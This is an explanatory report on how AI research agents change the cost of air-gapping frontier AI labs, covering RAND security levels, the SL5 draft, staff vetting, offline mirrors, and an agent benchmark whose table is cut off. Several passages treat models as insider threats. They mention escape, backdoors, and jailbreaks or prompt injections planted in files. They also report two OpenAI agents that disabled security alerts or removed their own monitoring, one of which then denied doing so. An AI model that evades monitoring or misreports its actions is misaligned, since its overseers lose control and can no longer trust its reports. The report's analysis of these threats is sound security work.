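# How AI automation of research changes the cost of isolating frontier AI development

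## What isolating an AI lab means, and what it costs human researchers

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Isolating a lab means disconnecting the networks that hold its models and research from the internet. Security specialists propose this to stop foreign intelligence services from copying a model over the network, and to stop a model that has escaped its developers' control from copying itself out. Governments have long kept secret work on separate networks in sealed rooms. AI labs mostly have not, in large part because researchers work more slowly without internet access, and a lab that works more slowly than its competitors may not stay at the frontier for long.

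Most people who have considered the cost of isolating an AI lab had human researchers in mind. By autumn 2026, though, research agents (AI systems that use tools to plan, code, run or analyse experiments over many steps) were doing much of the work, which could raise or lower the cost of isolation.

Automating research lowers some of the costs of isolating an AI lab and raises others. Agents don't need background checks or housing near the data centre, and a lab with few employees has fewer people to inconvenience. But agents use the internet too, they produce work faster than anyone can inspect it, and a week's delay holds back more research when research moves faster. Nobody has published a measurement of the total cost, so its parts have to be examined separately.

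### Three things called isolation

People use the word for arrangements that differ enormously in price.

The least disruptive form of isolation is to remove internet access only from an agent's working environment. A lab can run the agent's code inside a confined physical or virtual machine with no outside connection. This hampers the agent's task, but researchers can still use the internet as usual.

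Building a closed store for the model weights takes more work. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The standard work on protecting them comes from RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, whose researchers chose to focus on weights partly because protecting them looked feasible. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes them awkward to smuggle out, and most people who use the model can work through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. A lab can keep its weights in a closed store and still let its staff use the internet.

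An isolated lab, as the term is used here, is one whose whole research network is air-gapped, meaning that it has no network connection of any kind to outside networks. This is the expensive version of isolation, in which the offices are behind the air gap along with the data centre. A connected lab is one whose research network reaches the internet.

Even after securing its model weights, a lab has reason to isolate its whole research network to protect algorithmic secrets, the research findings and code that would let a rival build a comparable model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes how these are scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, so no lab can lock them up as a single file. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort on lab security, noted in a talk on data centres that such a secret can be a couple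 of lines of code (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for months would not stop a couple of lines, so the lab has to close off the network where people write and discuss them. An engineer can still memorise the idea and walk out with it, so an air gap for this purpose also requires background checks.

The purpose of the isolation matters as much as its extent. RAND dealt only with preventing theft of the weights. Thiergart added a second purpose, keeping AI systems from escaping, and argued that labs should treat their own models as a new type of insider threat. She thought that strong containment gains time, but that no specification could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely.

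An outside thief has to get into a lab's systems before taking anything out. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) is already inside, with legitimate access to code and machines, so it only needs a way out. A lab that worries mainly about escaping agents might therefore get a lot of protection from cutting off its agents' internet access while leaving its staff connected, which disrupts research less than isolating everyone. The same measure gives little protection against a foreign service stealing the lab's methods, because the service can still get in through staff laptops. A claim that isolation is easy or ruinous is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies the arrangement and the threat.

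### RAND's five levels and the SL5 draft

RAND sorted security into five levels according to the attacker that a system can probably withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically, and Level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees. At Level 4, a system withstands most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which the top states can mount more than a hundred times a year. Security Level 5, or SL5, is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are cumulative, and the researchers built them from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. One of the 38 is digital access to air-gapped networks, so an air gap makes theft harder but does not rule it out. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing Level 2 and getting solidly to Level 3, since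 labs do not publish their security levels.

RAND's levels describe attackers and list measures, but they don't set out how to build a lab that meets them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a plan for the top level. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from the labs, data centre operators and government specialists. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. It is far from a complete standard, because it covers only measures that a lab must start years in advance, such as buildings and chips.

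The design centres on the SL5 Network, the air-gapped network on which a lab develops, trains and internally uses its models. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links, and it can include ordinary city offices if they meet the same physical requirements. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which are isolated more strictly than the rest of it. An enclave holds the protected models' weights and the systems that need direct access to them for training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and interpretability research (studying a model's internal workings). Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run there, and hardware restricts how much data can leave.

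In Thiergart and colleagues' design, a research agent's model runs inside the enclave, as the rule on inference requires, but the code it writes for experiments runs outside, on confined machines with few privileges elsewhere in the SL5 Network. This lets agents try out code that no human has fully reviewed. It helps less with experiments that need the protected weights themselves, because that work belongs in the enclave under the enclave's rules.

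The drafters intended the design to suit automated research. They name "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D" as a primary use case for SL5, and they expect such a lab to get more of its value from internal research than from serving customers. They also list misaligned models among the threats, and note that much of the defence against them overlaps with defence against states. So far, however, version 0.1 is mainly a plan for keeping states out, and it contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

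### What the researchers give up

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion that strong security can significantly reduce research efficiency, and gave two examples when asked. In the first, whenever researchers want to do something non-basic with the model weights, another person chosen at random must inspect in detail all the code and commands they run. In the second, the data centre and the office are air-gapped, so researchers have no internet access. He did not think tighter physical security would be much of a difficulty.

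The first example takes a lot of staff time because it occupies two people with one person's work. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher touches the weights ten times a day and each inspection takes twenty minutes. The colleagues who inspect lose a combined three hours or more each day, and the researcher spends those hours waiting or switching tasks. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a milder rule, under which two people must authorise sensitive operations, above all those that involve protected models or the keys to them, and each lab decides which operations count as sensitive. A lab that drew the list narrowly would lose far less time than Greenblatt's version implies, but would also catch less.

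His second example affects everyone on the network, including people who never work with the weights. A researcher at an isolated desk cannot look up an error message, download a software package or open a paper published that morning. The draft does allow zones in the same building that have no network path to anything protected, so a researcher could presumably browse in one of them. They could not bring what they found straight back on a memory stick, because incoming data has to wait in a separate staging system until the lab has screened it.

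Greenblatt may have dismissed the burden of physical security too quickly. Guards and locks don't hinder research much, but an air gap also restricts where people can work. Thiergart and colleagues place every access point to the SL5 Network inside "Red Zones", which are sealed rooms with interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, unless a safety code requires them, no windows. Researchers could no longer work from home or check a training run by phone. Thiergart considered it extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data centre in the desert, because none of them want to. The draft therefore allows city offices on the network, which spares engineers the move but requires the lab to build sealed offices.

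Thiergart judged the American government's clearance process too slow for vetting staff in the AI industry, and noted that labs rely on many foreign technical staff, some of whom may be irreplaceable. She also thought that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret programmes, under which staff know only what their own task requires, would reduce productivity too much to be practical. The draft instead uses a private vetting scheme with five tiers. Everyone fills in a long background disclosure modelled on the government's form, and the lab repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. Staff in the upper tiers report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs and give notice of travel, and those in the top tier remain under restrictions after they leave.

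The draft requires all access to the SL5 Network to take place inside Red Zones. Only people with the top clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, these rules mean that every researcher who uses the network needs either the top clearance or an escort. Yet the draft describes the top tier as one for custodians of the weights, which sounds like a small group. A later version may resolve this mismatch. If it does not, vetting and escorts could easily become the largest burden that isolation places on human researchers.

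The burden of lost internet access, sealed offices and vetting grows with the number of people on the network. Inspection by a second person takes more work as the number of sensitive actions rises, whether people or agents take them. A lab that hands its research to agents has fewer people but vastly more actions, which is much of the reason both answers to the opening question can sound sensible.

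Neither Greenblatt nor Thiergart measured the pace loss, the fraction by which all this reduces a lab's speed of research. Greenblatt gave no number, and Thiergart's "prohibitive" is an informed judgement about one practice. That judgement perhaps carries some weight because it came from somebody whose job is to make strong security workable.

### How much of the research AI already does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. Automation can mean help with any one of these steps or a team of agents doing all of them. The paper notes that benchmarks mostly test coding, and that it is unclear how far good scores lead to faster research in a real company. Evidence from inside the companies would be better, but the public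 depends almost entirely on what they choose to release, and the releases are patchy, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Anthropic has released the most data on how much of its research AI carries out. In September 2026 it published an index of the share of its research and development done by its own model, Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. On the scale Anthropic used, which it borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, an AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at that level or the one below, where the AI does large portions under close human direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.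 About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The method calls for some caution because Anthropic's own models did the assessment. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff performed them, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The scale may also have contributed to the steep rise, since an index that counts tasks past a threshold can jump when many tasks sit just below it and the model improves a little. Even so, measurement alone can't easily explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

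The pattern is similar for code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a news report on Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, says that human review of the code has become the constraint. Anthropic cited Amdahl's law: if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes only 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, because the rest takes as long as before.

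Until November 2026 all such figures came from the labs themselves. Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the previous one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower, going from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation to about 1.7 in another's, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

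METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out substantial caveats. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic used its right to redact, and METR acknowledged that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. The assessment also covers only one company, so it cannot show that other labs have sped up as much.

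Anthropic's own staff estimated a much larger gain. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the company's. The two figures conflict less than they appear to. To illustrate with Amdahl's formula (METR did not make this calculation), if half the work (*p* = 0.5) goes twelve times faster (*s* = 12) and the rest does not change, the lab as a whole speeds up about 1.85 times.

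Suppose that isolating the same toy lab makes the human half of the work take 10 percent longer and doesn't affect the rest. Before automation, the whole job takes 5 percent longer. After automation, the human half accounts for nearly all the elapsed time, so the same slowdown makes the job take about 9 percent longer. A lab with fewer people may well spend less on offices and background checks, but as long as the work still has to pass through those people, anything that slows them slows the lab by more than it did before automation.

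At Anthropic, the work still went through human researchers. METR's researchers heard that AI was mostly assisting staff, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, and he cited METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express notes.

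Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a statement of its aims, the SL5 Task Force expects automated research to arrive before SL5 on the default path. Automated research may be closer than that wording suggests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A lab that isolates itself at the end of the decade will probably be isolating mostly agents, along with however many people still have to approve their work.

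## Fewer people to house, vet and supervise

The best reason to expect isolation to get cheaper is that agents ought to be easier to isolate than people. Agents already run on the lab's own chips inside the data centre, while human researchers connect to those machines over a network from an office or from home. A lab that cuts the network has to move the researchers, and perhaps their families, or build a sealed office. If agents take over most of the research, the lab has to house, vet and watch only the people who are left, and there may not be many of them.

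### From 2,000 people to 100

Dean's *Security Forecast* (April 2025) supplements AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and follows a fictional company that stands in for the leading American lab. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees had access to the company's key research secrets in 2024 and that about 2,000 would through 2026. He expected the number to drop to about 200 in 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year.

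Dean defines access narrowly, counting only the most useful 20 kilobytes of plain text, a few pages, from all of a lab's sensitive information of the past 30 days. An employee has "privileged access" if the lab authorises them to see more than a tenth of that, or roughly 300 words. The threshold is low because Dean counts a month's secrets as lost if an attacker gets 1 kilobyte of the most useful 10, whereas copying the weights means moving about 2 terabytes. (He calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures make it two billion.) A person can memorise a kilobyte, so the lab has to limit how many people see this information.

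Dean calls an employee with privileged access "compromised" if they are actively leaking to the other side, either as a spy or under coercion. He assumes that about 0.5 percent are compromised at first, which he considers roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He assumes the rate peaks at 1 percent in 2026 as governments take more interest in AI. At these rates, 10 to 20 people would be compromised in a group of 2,000, and 1 or 2 in a group of 200.

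One leaker is enough to lose a kilobyte, so the chance of having at least one matters more than the expected number. The table shows both, calculated from Dean's rates. The last column is an illustration, not part of his forecast, and assumes that every employee is equally likely to leak, independently of the others.

| People with privileged access | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one |
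|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 to 20 | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 to 2 | 63 to 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 to 1 | 39 to 63% |
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 5 to 10% |

Cutting the staff from 2,000 to 200 reduces the expected number of spies by 90 percent, but the lab is still more likely than not to have at least one. Dean's security levels require a lab to stop the attacker 95 percent of the time. To meet that standard by cutting staff alone, a lab would have to shrink to about ten people at the lower rate, or five at the higher rate.

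Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, and thought it likely that at least one spy or coerced person would remain among 200 heavily scrutinised employees. In his forecast, the last spy loses access during the cut to 100. The company still doesn't reach the highest level of protection for its secrets until 2028, after it has relocated researchers, air-gapped its systems and started using superhuman AI for surveillance. The share of employees who are compromised might also change as the group shrinks. A foreign service with a tenth as many targets can spend ten times as much on each, and the lab can do the same with its vetting. Dean assumes the two efforts roughly cancel out.

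The saving on vetting is more dependable. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a lab rescreen its top-tier staff every 13 months. That comes to about 1,850 rescreenings a year for 2,000 people, or seven every working day, compared with fewer than one a day for 200 people. A small staff would also ease the mismatch in the SL5 draft over who needs the top clearance, because a lab with 100 researchers could perhaps give it to all of them. The lab might even get government vetting for them. Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need this because private checks can use only sources that a company may lawfully consult.

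So far, staff numbers have gone up. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, more than five times the roughly 940 it had when 2024 ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Over the same period, Claude came to write most of the company's code. Dean expected labs to keep hiring through 2026 and to cut access only in 2027, so this growth is consistent with his forecast. The total also includes sales and operations staff, so it is a poor guide to how many people can see the company's best recent ideas. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that thousands of researchers there build, modify and test training environments, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. That sounds much closer to Dean's figure of 2,000 than to his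 200.

Automation is only one cause of the fall in Dean's scenario. China steals the company's best model early in 2027, the American government steps in, and the company fires some employees and restricts what others can know. The company can manage this because automation has reduced its need for people who know what everyone else is doing. The scenario also assumes extreme automation. By December 2027, the fictional company's best model speeds up AI research a thousandfold, while METR's estimate of the real speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026 was about twofold. A lab with a twofold speed-up probably can't do without 19 out of every 20 of its best-informed researchers.

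Dean's 100 people are also fewer than an air gap would restrict. An employee who loses access to the best ideas may still work on the same network, and so in the same sealed rooms. The lab saves money on rooms and escorts only if such employees stop using the network altogether, for example because they move to product work in an ordinary office.

They could still be a risk there. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of plugging a hidden recorder into the back of a conference-room television. He had worked on the product team since July 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* adds the Justice Department's claim that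 he had no clearance for the room, where people regularly discuss confidential research. If these allegations are right, somebody who may well have fallen outside Dean's count tried to get at the secrets by entering a room he wasn't cleared for. Interlocking doors and a compulsory escort would have made that much harder, but a lab has to build the doors and provide the escorts however few researchers it employs.

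### Research teams in Iowa

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October 2026 that cutting data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere, according to the French technology outlet Clubic. Infocom reports that he also questioned whether the security gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI has avoided the problem for now by letting its researchers steer experiments remotely, even though it took its frontier models off the internet during training.

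Adler is right about an air gap around the data centre alone, but Thiergart and colleagues put theirs around a whole network, which can include offices in cities such as San Francisco. The encrypted link to each office passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. A researcher in San Francisco could then start experiments on machines in Iowa and query a protected model there, without either end being connected to the internet.

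Living in Iowa would not even help much with work on the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding in the Weight Enclave, the closed area that holds the protected models. A researcher has to write the code elsewhere and have it tested and signed before sending it in, which would take just as long for someone next to the machines.

The city office would still be an unusual place to work. The rules on clearances, escorts and having two people present apply there too, and the lab logs everything an escorted visitor does. The ban on wireless devices extends to cameras, microphones and video conferencing, so a team split between two cities couldn't hold a video call, or apparently even a voice call, from its desks. Team members would have to type to each other or leave the room. Guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is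 outside locked containers.

Some of the costs of housing, vetting and supervising staff are almost as high for a small staff as for a large one. Suppose a lab wants a room open day and night because its agents work through the night. Keeping two people there takes 336 hours of staff time a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs. Four such rooms would take the equivalent of less than 2% of the research staff at a lab with 2,000 cleared researchers, but about a third at a lab with 100. The smaller lab could clear other employees to fill the shifts, but that would reverse part of the reduction in cleared staff.

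The encrypted link is the weakest part of the reply to Adler. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They are discussing links between Weight Enclaves, which matter for training a model across several sites, but a link to an office would face the same attackers. If such links can't be secured, the researchers may have to live near the machines after all.

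Dean includes relocating researchers among the last steps towards the highest level of security, when only about 100 people have privileged access. Relocation might be feasible by then. A rich company could probably persuade 100 households to move to Iowa if it paid them enough, but it would have little hope of persuading several thousand. Adler's objection therefore applies most strongly to a lab that isolates itself early, while it still depends on a large research staff.

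### Agents as insiders

AI agents don't need security clearances, but Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as insider threats too. A background check can't address the risk that a model might sabotage research, so the lab has to confine its agents and monitor what they do.

Confining an agent makes it less useful. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways for a lab to stay under the Weight Enclave's limit on outgoing data. The lab could release only the model's answer and strip out its reasoning, but researchers outside would then see less of how the model reached the answer. Or the protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment and a less capable model outside the enclave could carry it out, but then the lab wouldn't be using its better model for that part of the research.

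Dean's arithmetic for employees doesn't carry over to agents. Each of 200 employees is a more or less separate spy risk, but agents that share a model also share its flaws, including any backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data). Vetting is cheaper in one way, because the lab can test a model once, at length, and learn something about every copy. It can also run tests that no employee would tolerate, such as staging the same temptation ten thousand times. But if the tests miss a flaw, it may go unnoticed because every copy has it, unless the lab uses a different model to monitor them.

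An agent can also go wrong after it has passed its tests. A foreign intelligence service needs money, leverage or patience to turn an employee, but it may be able to turn an agent with only some text, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions) hidden in a file the agent will read. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to screen incoding data for such text, but concede that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The law also deters people but cannot deter software. The OpenAI engineer, for example, faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

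Agents can do damage with no enemy involved. Clubic reports that two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring in early October 2026 while doing internal programming tasks. One switched off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitoring module and then told a user that it hadn't. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Vetting looks for disloyalty, debts and suspicious contacts, none of which would explain this incident. A better remedy is to put the monitoring where the agents it covers can't edit it.

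Someone has to build the monitoring system and respond to its alerts. Vetting costs grow with the number of employees, while monitoring costs grow with the amount of work agents do, so a lab that automates its research spends less on vetting and more on monitoring. Monitoring one agent may cost far less than vetting one person, especially if other models do most of the monitoring. Whether the total cost is lower depends on how many alerts a person has to review, and no lab has published figures that would settle this.

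### The people who stay

Rules that affect only a few people can still be expensive if all the research depends on those people. At Anthropic, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Engineers now spend more of their time directing Claude and reviewing its output. Since April 2026, the company's monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock pay. Delaying an engineer at a security door may therefore hold up computing work worth more than the engineer's salary.

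Suppose that the restrictions take 5 percent of every researcher's working time, and that 200 researchers now direct as much research as 2,000 used to. The restrictions slow research by 5 percent at either staff size. The smaller staff loses the equivalent of 10 researchers instead of 100, but each lost hour delays ten times as much research. Having fewer people therefore reduces the cost of rooms and vetting but not the slowdown in research.

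That bill is the part of isolation a frontier lab can most easily afford. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Sealed offices for a few thousand people would be a small expense by comparison, and lost research time is harder to make up.

The example assumes that agents stop whenever their supervisor does, which is too pessimistic. An agent with a long task and clear instructions can carry on while its supervisor fills in a disclosure form. Losing a supervisor's hours slows research most when a person has to decide what to try next, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The 45-fold rise in code also overstates how much more valuable each hour of a senior researcher's time has become, since Anthropic's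 models were improving only about twice as fast as before. An hour is probably worth several times more than it was.

Departures also hurt a small group more. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper, and holders could already exercise about half of them by value, IBTimes UK reports. The filing doesn't show how the options are spread across the staff, but many of the researchers the company would least like to lose can presumably afford to turn down a windowless office and restrictions that continue after they resign. Others may fail the vetting, including some of the foreign specialists Thiergart thought irreplaceable. A group of 2,000 researchers can probably cover for five who leave, but in a group of 100, those five might include the only person who understands why the last training run went wrong. The lab could keep such a person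 on outside the air gap, but they would be unable to work on the research it had isolated.

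## What research agents need from outside, and what can be copied in

Agents need fewer sealed rooms than human researchers do, but they may need more from the internet. A researcher at an isolated desk can often work from memory or ask a colleague, while an agent usually looks up an unfamiliar error message. If the message comes from a library that changed after the agent's model was trained, the model's training data won't contain the answer. If tens of thousands of agents each do slightly worse work without the web, that affects nearly everything a lab does.

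Probably the strongest argument that automation raises the cost of isolation is that research agents may become less productive when cut off from outside resources. A rich lab can pay for housing and vetting, but less productive agents do less research on the same computers. The loss depends on whether the lab can bring in copies of what its agents use, which varies a lot by resource.

### What a copy can replace

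| Outside resource | What an isolated lab can do | What it still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages, documentation, papers, public code | Keep a mirror (a complete local copy) and refresh it | The newest days or weeks |
| Open-weight models | Download the weights and run them inside | Very little |
| Commercial tools | Buy versions that run on its own machines | Products with no such version |
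| Rivals' closed models | Query them from a connected office and carry in the answers | Direct use by agents inside |
| Data from paid experts | Take delivery of finished files | Quick exchanges with the experts |
| User feedback | Bring in records from a separate customer network | Trials of unreleased models on real users |
| Live websites | Build imitations | The way real sites behave |

A lab can find out in advance which of these it depends on. Yonatan Cale, a software developer, worked for about six years on an air-gapped network. In *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer), he suggests that a lab get employees' consent to monitor which internet domains they use, then look for a substitute for each. Wikipedia can be downloaded. For social media, he proposes buying some employees a second computer and seeing whether they like it.

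The exercise should be easier with agents than with human staff. A lab can log every address the agents request, and they don't need internet access for personal use. The lab can also block one domain at a time and rerun old tasks to see which ones fail, a process that human staff would find miserable.

Rivals' closed models are the hardest to replace. A rival would have to install its weights on the isolated lab's hardware, and a frontier lab seems very unlikely to agree to that. Researchers at the isolated lab could still test a rival's model from a connected office to see how their own compares, but their agents couldn't consult it as they worked, for example to get a second opinion from a model that doesn't share their flaws. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could provide some of that help.

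### How big the copies are

Much of what a research agent looks up is in a few large collections. The Python Package Index (PyPI) distributes the libraries that most machine-learning code depends on, and PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects in 2025. Papers on AI usually appear first on arXiv, a free online archive that had received 2,980,812 submissions by March 2026 (*Monthly Submissions*). Software Heritage (2026), a non-profit archive of public source code, holds 27 billion files from 421 million projects. Common Crawl, also a non-profit, publishes a snapshot of part of the web every month (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

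| Collection | Size | New material |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 43.6 TB | About 10,700 files a day in 2025 |
| arXiv | Roughly 10 TB | About 100 GB a month |
| Common Crawl, one month | 91 TB compressed, or 6.3 TB as plain text | 479 million new addresses in June 2026 |
| Software Heritage | About 2,000 TB | 1.3 projects a second, or about 112,000 a day |

The table's size for arXiv is extrapolated from March 2023, when its files came to about 5.6 TB, on the assumption that they have kept growing by around 100 GB a month. A lab that wanted papers from every field could add the 60 million in OpenAlex's *Full-text PDFs*, which take up about 270 TB with their machine-readable versions.

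The five collections total about 2.4 petabytes. At an assumed $100 a terabyte, storing one copy would cost about $240,000, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. Organisations with much less money than a frontier lab already keep such copies. Software Heritage has a mirror in Greece, and a German one was close to joining in January 2026.

A lab could also leave out a lot of PyPI. The largest project there, at 665 GB, is a set of nightly test builds of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. All the versions of PyTorch, another such library, together take up 271 GB.

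Keeping the copy up to date takes more effort than making it. Common Crawl collected its June pages between the 2nd and the 18th and released them on the 22nd, so they were 4 to 20 days old by the time anyone could download them. The crawl is also only a sample of the web, so a lab that wanted particular sites in full, such as the documentation for its chips, would have to run its own crawler on a connected machine.

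For software, some delay is an advantage. PyPI's staff handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 92 percent of them within a day and all within four days. A mirror that copies packages only once they are a week old would therefore avoid much of the malware that users report quickly, though the lab would still have to delete anything PyPI removes later. A mirror also keeps working when PyPI has problems. For about two weeks in August 2026, some PyPI users got intermittent errors when downloading files, and a lab with its own mirror could have kept installing packages as usual.

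A lab that trains frontier models already has to bring in huge amounts of text for training. Indexing that text so agents can search it costs comparatively little. The lab then has an offline web copy, a stored and indexed copy of web content that agents use in place of the live internet. OpenAI started using one in October 2026.

### Moving data in one direction

The routine for getting software onto an isolated network is well established. The software company SUSE tells customers to download its AI platform on a connected machine, along with the models and packaged programs it needs. They then carry the files across and load them into local stores, and the isolated machines install from those. Sonatype's *Tech Spotlight SAGE Whitepaper* advertises a bundle for classified networks with an optional mirror of Maven Central, the main public archive of Java libraries.

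A data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction, is faster than carrying disks. In one common design, the outside end of a fibre-optic link has a transmitter and no receiver, so nothing can come back along it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes diodes for buildings that run protected models. At 10 gigabits a second, a diode could bring in all 2.4 petabytes in about 22 days, and a month of Common Crawl's plain text in under an hour and a half. A network with a diode isn't strictly air-gapped, because a connection exists. Thiergart and colleagues allow the SL5 Network no external connections, so a lab following their design would seem to have to use disks.

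When data comes in on disks or through a diode, agents inside can't request a page as a web browser does, because nothing can be sent out that way. Somebody outside has to guess what the agents will need, which is a good reason to copy whole collections and not single pages. If a paper is missing, a person could carry the request out. A list of requested papers would be a fair guide to what the lab is working on, but a connected lab reveals the same information all day in its search queries.

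The transfer itself probably won't cause the longest delay, because the SL5 draft also requires incoming data to wait in a staging area until software and a human reviewer have checked it for attacks. Even ordinary files can contain attacks. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files that websites publish as guides for AI models and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them.

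### Inputs that depend on people outside

A mirror can't include data that doesn't exist yet, such as records of how customers will use a new model. These records show a lab which answers customers reject, what they try to do and where the model fails. An isolated lab can still serve customers on a separate network and bring in the records like any other data. But it can't easily test a half-finished model on a sample of users and look at the results the next morning, because the weights would first have to leave the protected network.

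The same difficulty affects data that labs buy. Outside experts write problems and worked solutions for training, and a lab can carry in the finished files. But if it wants experts to grade an unreleased model's answers, it has to send the answers out or bring the experts in, and under the SL5 draft the experts would need a clearance or an escort to enter. An isolated lab would probably buy more finished problems and less grading of its newest model.

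Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. A supplier can deliver one as software, which the lab can copy in much as it would a package, but the supplier can't log in to see what happened when it breaks. Environments that use real websites are harder to copy in. A stored copy of an airline's page shows the booking form but doesn't book anything, so the lab has to build a working imitation of the site, which will behave only in the ways its builders thought of.

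Agents can take over part of this work by writing problems, grading answers and building imitation websites, so the lab needs fewer deliveries from outside. But they can't find out what customers will want next year. Losing quick feedback from users is a modest drawback for a lab whose models mostly do internal research, but it could be one of the largest drawbacks of isolation for a lab that depends on selling a chatbot.

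### Agents with and without the web

The closest thing to a direct test is *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave an agent 51 results from 24 published papers in applied mathematics, mostly on optimisation, and had it construct the proofs. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra graded the proofs against 331 checkpoints that the agent never saw.

They ran the tasks under three kinds of access and kept the model, the agent's design and the scoring the same. The agent had either no web access, a frozen search tool that returned only the titles, abstracts and basic details of papers released before a cut-off date, or the live web. The counts of complete proofs below are calculated from the published percentages.

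| Access | Proof score (out of 100) | Complete proofs (out of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.3 | 18 |
| Frozen abstracts | 75.2 | 20 |
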